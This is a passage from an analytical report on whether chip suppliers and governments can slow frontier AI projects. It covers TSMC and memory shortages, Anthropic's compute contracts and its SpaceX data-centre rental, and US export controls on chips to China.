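Such quick changes in the lead make it hard for a supplier to slow the leading company. Chips keep arriving for nearly four months after TSMC refuses new orders, and at the recent pace the lead changes about twice in that time. The leader's deliveries might therefore stop only after another company has overtaken it.

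Chinese models also seem close to the leading American ones. In April 2026 scores listed by Tech Jacks Solutions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had 158 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Claude Opus 4.7 156, and Qwen3.5-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 155. Epoch AI had confirmed only Claude's score, so there is reason for some caution about Qwen's. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", but it measures the gap in test results rather than months, and a few points can take months to make up.

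Späth (2026) writes in *The Great AI Game* that models anyone can download have also consistently closed the gap to the best models within months. He thinks the future gap depends on whether the leading companies can stop others from copying their models cheaply. A capability is especially hard to stop when the runner-up is an open model, because refusing chips to its developer doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

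All these comparisons use released models, so they could miss a laboratory's lead in unreleased ones. Laboratories have the computing power to build such a lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. These figures don't show how good its unreleased models are. A chip supplier wouldn't know either, since it sees a customer's orders but not its experiments.

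### Where the shortages were

According to Epoch AI, the tightest shortage for AI accelerators moved from packaging in late 2024 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon came to use nearly all the world's HBM supply. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

By 2026, processor wafers had become scarce too. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that all the main accelerator families are moving to N3, a TSMC manufacturing process that had mostly been used for phone and PC chips. The table's shares for packaging and HBM cover only the four large designers.

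| Input | Makers | Share used for AI | When it was scarcest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | 80–85% by late 2025 | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all in late 2025 | From 2025, probably through 2027 |
| N3 wafers | TSMC | Just under 60% in 2026, and a forecast 86% in 2027 | From late 2025 |

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of advanced chip manufacturing. In 2025, demand from phones and PCs could still have kept most of its advanced wafer factories busy without any AI customers. But if TSMC refused every AI customer in 2027, it would need other buyers for most of its N3 wafers. Phone makers squeezed out by the shortage would take some of them, but phone sales are weakening and many new phone designs are moving to the next process, N2. Refusing the whole AI industry would therefore cost TSMC much more than it would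 have in 2025.

Memory makers depend on AI customers, but one that refused an AI customer could use the wafers for ordinary memory and lose little. Some of its equipment for stacking HBM would stand idle. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues report that ordinary memory has become so expensive that its profit margins are close to or above those on existing HBM contracts. A project that wants extra HBM will therefore probably have to pay more than current contract prices.

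### How suppliers rationed their customers

TSMC has refused some of its largest customers part of the capacity they wanted. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google design its accelerators, reportedly asked for more manufacturing capacity, and CNAS says TSMC turned them down. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand was roughly three times what the company could produce. Customers have since booked its N2 capacity through 2028, and one planned factory in Arizona was fully booked before construction began.

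Google reportedly hadn't secured enough packaging capacity, and apparently for this reason, analysts cut their forecasts of its 2026 production from four million accelerators to three million. TSMC was running close to its limits, so it probably used the space for other customers' chips. If so, the shortfall benefited Google's competitors and hardly changed the total computing power available for AI.

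CNAS reports that TSMC reserved capacity for customers with a long record of dependable demand, such as Apple, even when they paid less. Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers received clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. Both accounts could be right if TSMC protected Apple's usual orders but gave most of any additional capacity to AI chips.

TSMC's caution comes from earlier booms. To be sure of getting enough chips during the shortage after the pandemic, customers ordered more than they needed, and manufacturers then built too much capacity. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new plant and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which helped cause the present shortage.

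A supplier with this worry may prefer a reliable runner-up to a leader that offers more. Suppose the leader would pay TSMC 100 for a batch of chips and a reliable runner-up would pay 90. If there is a one-in-five chance that the leader will cancel and leave TSMC with nothing, the leader's offer is worth 80 on average. TSMC would then expect to earn more by selling to the runner-up, so when customers are nearly equal, refusing the leader can raise TSMC's earnings instead of slightly lowering them.

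Small changes in wafer allocation could matter a great deal to one project. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would be enough for about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs, or 0.7 million of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. The 1.5 million TPUs would equal half of Google's forecast production for the year. But the chips would also need memory and packaging.

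Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because its decisions help determine which AI companies can grow. Neither they nor CNAS describes TSMC using this position to influence how anyone trains or uses AI. TSMC seems to have wanted dependable orders and high utilisation. Long contracts also limit its discretion, since it has promised much of its capacity to particular customers and would have to break an agreement to cut one off.

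### How buyers tried to protect themselves

Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes the software Anthropic built to spread work among these chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier. If Nvidia refused to sell, Anthropic could move some work to TPUs. That option weakens Nvidia's leverage even if Anthropic never uses it, but does little to weaken TSMC's, because TSMC makes all four kinds of chip.

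Chip buyers have some alternatives to TSMC. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's chips, although Tesla also uses TSMC for them, and Samsung has begun supplying part of Nvidia's data-centre business. Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging to different degrees, and other companies can do some of the packaging that TSMC does. Like the second manufacturer in the earlier bargaining example, these alternatives would protect a small buyer better than they would protect several large projects that TSMC refused at once.

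Some buyers have tried to increase the supply of memory. Epoch AI writes that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the ASML machines inside them. Such offers remove much of the risk that makes memory companies reluctant to expand. The customer presumably gets a claim on the new output, but it also ties more of its money to one supplier, and the line won't produce anything for years.

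Other projects are making their existing hardware last longer. CNAS quotes Meta's plan to keep some older data centres running because new servers can't keep up with demand. A project that does this can hold out longer if a supplier refuses to sell to it, though it has to use less efficient chips.

Long contracts have been the main protection. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes the commitments in Anthropic's confidential prospectus of September 2026. About 80% of the total was non-cancelable or required payment whether or not Anthropic used the computing power.

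| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | End date | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | None without paying any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Not stated | Largely none, except after a default |
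| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |

The commitments kept growing, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* puts the total in the amended prospectus of 10 November at about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

These contracts give Anthropic supply at a time when new customers may find none at any price. In exchange, Anthropic has given up most of its power to leave a supplier. It can't threaten to move the committed work from Google to Amazon, because it would still have to pay Google. Even with the contracts, Anthropic warns investors that suppliers might reduce, reprice or end its access. A contract offers little protection if a government orders the supplier to stop.

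The suppliers have also taken a risk. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing quickly. If one supplier cut it off and its growth stopped, the others might not be paid, so they would have a reason to offer it replacement capacity if they had any.

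Anthropic is also trying to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it computing power while selling competing AI. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and hires other companies to provide the buildings, electricity and daily operation. If a data-centre partner refused to continue, Anthropic might be able to move the chips elsewhere, which a cloud customer can't do. But moving them would be slow, and Anthropic would still need a supplier for the next generation of chips.

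### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several suppliers own part of Anthropic or have promised to invest in it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025 Nvidia committed up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion.

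Nvidia might have invested in Anthropic to keep its customers competing. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, so if either became the sole leader in AI, Nvidia would lose much of its business at the frontier. Helping Anthropic stay close to the lead makes that less likely. But Nvidia could also have invested because it expected a good return, or because it wanted Anthropic to buy more GPUs and fewer TPUs.

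The investments may have kept the race close, but they don't show that the suppliers intended this. The clearest sign of intent would be a supplier rescuing a project that was about to drop out. Anthropic was in no such trouble, as CNAS reports that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Amazon also made its additional $20 billion depend on milestones, which does more to reward a successful project than to rescue a failing one.

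AMD's deal ties its investment more directly to its chips. Forkast reports that AMD is committing up to $5 billion to Anthropic alongside two gigawatts of its accelerators, starting in the first half of 2027. CNA puts the expected value of that computing capacity above $20 billion, so up to a quarter of what Anthropic spends could come back to the company as investment from AMD. The deal gives AMD a large customer in a market that Nvidia dominates and gives Anthropic another source of chips.

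Owning shares in an AI project makes a supplier's threat to stop selling it chips less believable. Suppose the supplier owns 10% of the project, and a cut-off would reduce the project's value by $50 billion. The supplier would lose $5 billion on its shares, as well as any profit it gave up on the chips. If a government ordered the cut-off, the supplier would have more reason to lobby against it.

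Anthropic has limited how much influence a supplier can gain by owning its shares. According to Daily Sabah, a special share controlled by a majority vote of Anthropic's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. An independent body elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore have more influence over Anthropic through the computing power they rent to it than through the shares they own.

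According to Forkast, a separate company buys TPUs with debt that relies on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's, then leases the chips to Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom might have to, so it could hardly join other companies in refusing to supply Anthropic without risking its own money.

### Renting from a rival

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from a competitor, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had acquired his AI company xAI, the maker of the Grok models. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to the data centre, Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Musk had accused Anthropic's AI of being "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier, according to IBTimes UK.

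Anthropic needed computing power quickly. It had planned for tenfold growth a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had already been limiting how much customers could use Claude.

SpaceX was having trouble using Colossus 1 itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and slow communication made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres. The company's AI business had also lost about $2.5 billion in the March quarter. The original rent of $1.25 billion a month would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter, more than that loss. A near-equal rival may therefore prefer collecting rent to depriving a competitor of chips, especially if it can't use the chips well itself.

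Anthropic was to rent computing power from SpaceX through May 2029, but either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes these terms from SpaceX's share prospectus, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also reports them. Musk later said SpaceX had asked for the short commitment. In Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, he promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging", but said SpaceX might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce.

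SpaceX also said it could replace Anthropic as a customer. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a letter in which SpaceX told the American securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. SpaceX had a reason to exaggerate, since it was arguing that it didn't depend heavily on Anthropic and so didn't need to publish the contracts. But it does have at least one other large customer. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google, which rents out computing power to another competitor, pays SpaceX $920 million a month.

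PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly two and a half to four months of the original rent. If SpaceX found another tenant immediately, forcing the move would cost it little. But if the data centre stood empty for more than four months, SpaceX would lose more in rent than the move cost Anthropic.

The two companies came to depend on each other more as the deal grew. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing power was delivered. SpaceX received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Even in a shortage, SpaceX would find it harder to replace a customer for that much computing power than to replace one for the smaller, original contract.

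Under the October terms, Anthropic and SpaceX also agreed to wait longer before either could give notice, until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Musk was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. No one had reported a cancellation by mid-November.

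The 90-day clause will help whichever company has the better alternative in 2027. If chips are still scarce, SpaceX can threaten to rent its chips to Google or use them for Grok. If chips have become plentiful, Anthropic can threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowers the rent.

### Is the shortage ending?

GPU rents were still rising in early 2026. According to figures cited by CNAS, Nvidia's H100, released in 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Rent for the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to over $5.04 in mid-March. SpaceX's original deal with Anthropic covered about 325,000 GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that number, Anthropic pays roughly $5.30 per GPU per hour if it uses them all the time. Many of the GPUs were older models, so Anthropic seems to have paid a premium to get so many at once.

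Computing power seemed scarce later in the year. In its October filing, Anthropic still said that customer demand exceeded its computing power, and in November Musk said that Google wanted more computing power from SpaceX.

Forecasts of when the shortages will end differ by component. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's supply to remain short for two years from March 2026, and the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Companies that sell scarce chips benefit from saying the shortage will last, because it encourages customers to sign long contracts now. But they have also been slow to build factories, which suggests they aren't certain it will.

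As in the bargaining examples, a single supplier would have much less leverage if every project could buy all the chips it wanted. A refusal by all the main suppliers would still hurt a project with near-equal rivals as much as before.

An end to the chip shortage might shift leverage from TSMC and the memory makers to utilities and data-centre landlords. Microsoft was more worried about electricity than chips in late 2025, while OpenAI said in early 2026 that chips had become its main constraint. If chip factories catch up, projects may again be waiting for power connections and data centres.

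Cheaper computing power would also help some projects more than others. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon until 2036 and Google until 2033, so it might keep paying for expensive capacity after the market price fell. A runner-up with fewer contracts could buy at the new price and catch up, though it would first have to get through the shortage with less capacity under contract.

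## American chip controls on China as a test of cutting off a rival

Since October 2022, the American government has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines needed to make them, out of China. This is the largest cut-off of near-peer AI projects so far. It differs from TSMC's rationing in the recent shortage because the government imposed it on a supplier, Nvidia, that wanted to keep selling to China.

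### From banning sales to banning rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first rules, which limited China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed just inside the limits. In October 2023, BIS tightened the limits and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries so that buyers there couldn't pass chips on to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

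Nvidia then sold China another weakened chip, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence. Washington lifted the restriction in July. In August, the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

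Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to China for a 25% fee to the US government. Under the resulting rule of January 2026, BIS considers each application separately instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By August, Nvidia was telling investors that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales, The Korea Times reports in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

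Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly address renting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a deal in which Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

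BIS announced a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s, a small fraction of what Tencent rented. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

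Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to measure the rule's effects. The House has passed a bill that would give the government broader power over cloud services, but the Senate had not approved it as of late November.

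### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That is about a third of the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. Adding Epoch AI's figures for legal and domestic supply gives China a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 8% to 9% of the world total.

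Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.2 million. If its stock was growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, smuggling put it four to five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Smuggling therefore undid part of the controls' effect, but still left China with far less supply than it could have had in an open market.

These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says so little is known about renting and smuggling that estimates of China's computing power are reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

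Renting computing power overseas may matter more to China than smuggling chips from now on. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which cites the forecast, says the rule's effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces it.

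Washington's decisions about legal sales could have an even larger effect. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four.

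### Huawei as a substitute

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. It reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated performance.

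Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027, even though it makes generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can produce.

Huawei's main problem is memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how few of its chips can use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China.

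| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 910C that Huawei sold in 2025 also contained processors made by TSMC. A project that runs on Huawei's chips is therefore less independent of TSMC and the Korean memory makers than it looks.

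SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about processors, estimating that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced factories to them. Huawei's output could therefore rise quickly if Chinese companies learned to make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although each chip would still be much weaker than Nvidia's.

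### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that American sales keep China dependent on American technology, while a ban forces Chinese companies to innovate. He has a financial reason to say so, since he values China's AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the United States is right not to sell, but he has an interest too, because Chinese developers compete with his company.

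Some evidence supports Huang's view. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes panic in China after the 2022 ban, then a turn to hardware from companies other than Nvidia. More recently, Alibaba's chief executive said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Training is the harder test for Chinese chips, because until recently most developers used them only to run finished models.

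But Beijing also pushes its companies towards Chinese chips even when American ones are available. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) reports a November 2025 order that new data centres with state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. In December, Beijing required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms. It then restricted imports of the H200 after Trump had allowed them. American sales can't make Chinese companies very dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let them buy freely.

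Huang could reply that Beijing learned from years of controls not to rely on American chips. This would fit the bargaining model by Clayton and colleagues, in which countries that expect coercion build their own alternatives. The H200 episode can't show what Beijing would have done without the controls, so it weakens the case for selling now more than it weakens the claim that the 2022 ban was a mistake.

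A lack of HBM limits Huawei's output, so the extra orders it gets from the ban on Nvidia's chips don't quickly lead to more chips. They would if Huawei had idle factories and too few customers. New customers can provide money for factories and improve Huawei's software by using it, but both take years. In the short term, the controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore hold Huawei back more than the ban on Nvidia's chips helps it.

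### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have come closer to the American ones while the controls have been in force, and the April 2026 test scores given earlier were almost level. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up sooner or overtaken the Americans, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the controls failed.

The growth models help explain how China can stay so close to the United States with so few chips. Suppose the best Chinese project has a tenth of the computing power of the best American one. If chips and software each bring threefold growth a year, the Chinese project should be about a year behind. If its software instead improves 60-fold a year, which is MIRI's estimate for a project that is catching up, it would be only about five months behind.

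Halving the Chinese project's computing power again would add nearly four months to the lag in the first case and about seven weeks in the second. Controls that also slowed the growth of its computing power would have a larger effect, because the lag would grow every year. These illustrations suggest that copying can make up for a lot of missing hardware.

One way to copy a better model is distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. American companies have recently tried to prevent this, while Washington was restricting chip rentals. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from having fewer chips and how much from the limits on distillation.

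Chinese developers disagree about how badly they need American chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the mood after the November rule was worried, and that the rule and the measures against distillation amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, also expected acute pressure on companies that train large models. But Jia Zijian, whose company makes educational software, saw little effect on firms like his, because they rarely train their own models and don't need the most powerful chips when they do.

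Investors seem to have agreed that the rule would hurt model developers. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that Z.ai's shares fell 6.8% the day after the announcement, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%. Huawei has been more confident, with board member Tao Jingwen saying that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome the shortage, according to Geopolitechs. Huawei sells chips, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, and Epoch AI's production estimates suggest he was wrong.

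### Where the refused chips went

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for the Chinese market and moved its TSMC capacity for them to its newer Vera Rubin chips. finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie schwächer* (2026) connects the decision to demand from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Nvidia still had about 250,000 H200s in stock, and Exame's *Nvidia paralisa fabricação de chips H200 para China e tem nova estratégia* (2026) says the company would need about three months to restart supply.

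Nvidia's experience with the H200 supports the claim that other customers make a cut-off easier. Huang said in January that Nvidia's results for the year wouldn't depend on whether H200s shipped to China, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達攻VR平台 台廠吃補 H200銷陸受阻* (2026). American companies wanted the newer chips, so Nvidia could give up uncertain Chinese orders without leaving its TSMC capacity unused. However, the Chinese government was also blocking the chips, so this wasn't purely an American refusal.

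Washington had already given American buyers priority. Under the January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter had to certify that making chips for China wouldn't take manufacturing capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. That is hard to promise in a shortage, when almost any chip for China uses capacity that somebody else wants, so the rule allowed sales to China mainly when Nvidia needed them less.

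Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that, after the November rule, sellers also sought other buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have served Chinese companies. The rule still allows small rentals, but the sellers told neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to stop serving Chinese firms altogether if they wanted to keep buying. With so many other customers, a seller has little reason to risk breaking the law to supply one that might be renting to China.

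It isn't clear who bought these chips or at what price. If American AI companies bought them, the rule helped China's rivals as well as hurting China, though by the earlier arithmetic each company probably gained little.

### Many suppliers, several governments

The controls work only if many suppliers take part, including TSMC and the Korean memory makers. SMIC can't make chips as dense as TSMC's because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of chipmaking machines. If ASML could sell SMIC its best machines, China could eventually make much better chips of its own, however strictly Washington restricted Nvidia's sales.

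Smaller companies can also undermine the controls. The US Justice Department has accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on towards China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points to another sign of smuggling in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

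Nvidia's role in the diversion of chips to China is disputed. Senators questioned Huang on 3 December 2026 about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips than it imported. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes his testimony that he believed Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. A lawmaker cited in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said Huang had acknowledged two days before testifying that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules.

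Lost sales hurt some suppliers more than others. Nvidia has reportedly written off billions of dollars on unsold chips designed to comply with earlier rules, but it can sell its new chips elsewhere. Data-centre owners in South-East Asia have fewer options. American cloud companies alone have invested more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years to use much of the region's computing power. An owner who built for those customers may lose a great deal by obeying the rule.

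Governments in South-East Asia want to keep that investment, but they also depend on American chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. BIS can restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or blacklist their companies. This pressure may work while American chips are the best available and Huawei has few to spare. If Huawei could supply the region, Washington's threats would be less effective.

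### What China won with rare earths

China is the world's largest producer of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during a trade war over tariffs, it began restricting exports of some of them. Shortages hit American carmakers' supply chains within weeks, and analysts cited in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026) think this helped get Trump to negotiate.

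In September, Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by a blacklisted company. The change could affect thousands of firms, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. On 9 October, China expanded its rare-earth controls to five more metals and announced extra scrutiny of exports for semiconductors. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea.

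Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) sets out the terms. Washington halved its fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10%, dropped its threat of a 100% tariff and agreed to suspend the subsidiaries rule. According to the Federal Register (2025), the suspension ran until 9 November 2026. In return, China paused its October controls for a year, ended investigations into American chip companies and promised to resume buying American soybeans.

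China also gained a tacit understanding, according to NDTV Profit, that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying the minerals. But the main controls on advanced chips remained. Trump offered the H200 less than six weeks after the truce, but it is unclear whether rare earths had anything to do with it.

In Beijing's view, the November 2026 rule broke the understanding after about a year. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The pause on its wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, so Beijing can still retaliate soon.

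Rare earths give China leverage only until its customers find other sources. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. That may be optimistic, but Washington now has a strong reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China, just as Beijing has a reason to pay for Huawei's factories.

### Delay without prevention

The controls have limited China's supply of computing power much more clearly than they have slowed its AI. Chinese companies have had to smuggle chips, rent them abroad and buy weaker ones at home, and Huawei won't be able to replace Nvidia for several years. Estimates of the lost computing power vary widely, but none of those above puts Huawei's output close to Nvidia's. The delay to Chinese models is harder to measure and could be only a few months.

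Chinese developers have nearly matched American models on public tests despite the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* finds the same pattern in the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed rivals' access to technology but didn't prevent it. A delay can still be valuable, for example if the United States uses it to build defences against a dangerous capability before China has it. But if any AI system with that capability would be dangerous, whoever built it, denying chips to China leaves the danger from American systems in place.

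China was also behind when the controls began, so the controls can't show what happens when a supplier cuts off the leader, including whether a near-equal soon takes its place. Cutting off a runner-up doesn't delay the world's best AI, because the leader carries on as before and may get the runner-up's chips.

Washington also had unusually favourable incentives. It was protecting its own companies' lead, so a cut-off could still serve its purpose even if it failed to stop a capability. Refusing chips to OpenAI or Google would hold back an American company while Chinese developers caught up. Washington's measures against Anthropic in 2026, including a June export order on its models, are closer to that case.

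The controls also targeted a country, and China could block imports, order data centres to use Chinese chips, pay for new factories and threaten American carmakers. A company that lost its chip supply would have few of these options unless its government took its side, so the same restrictions might hurt it much more.

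## The US government's measures against one company, Anthropic, in 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's other near-equals continued operating as before. In February and March the government blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, and in June it restricted who could use the company's two newest models. Neither measure stopped Anthropic from getting chips, although the first version of the blacklist might have if the government had enforced it.

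### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

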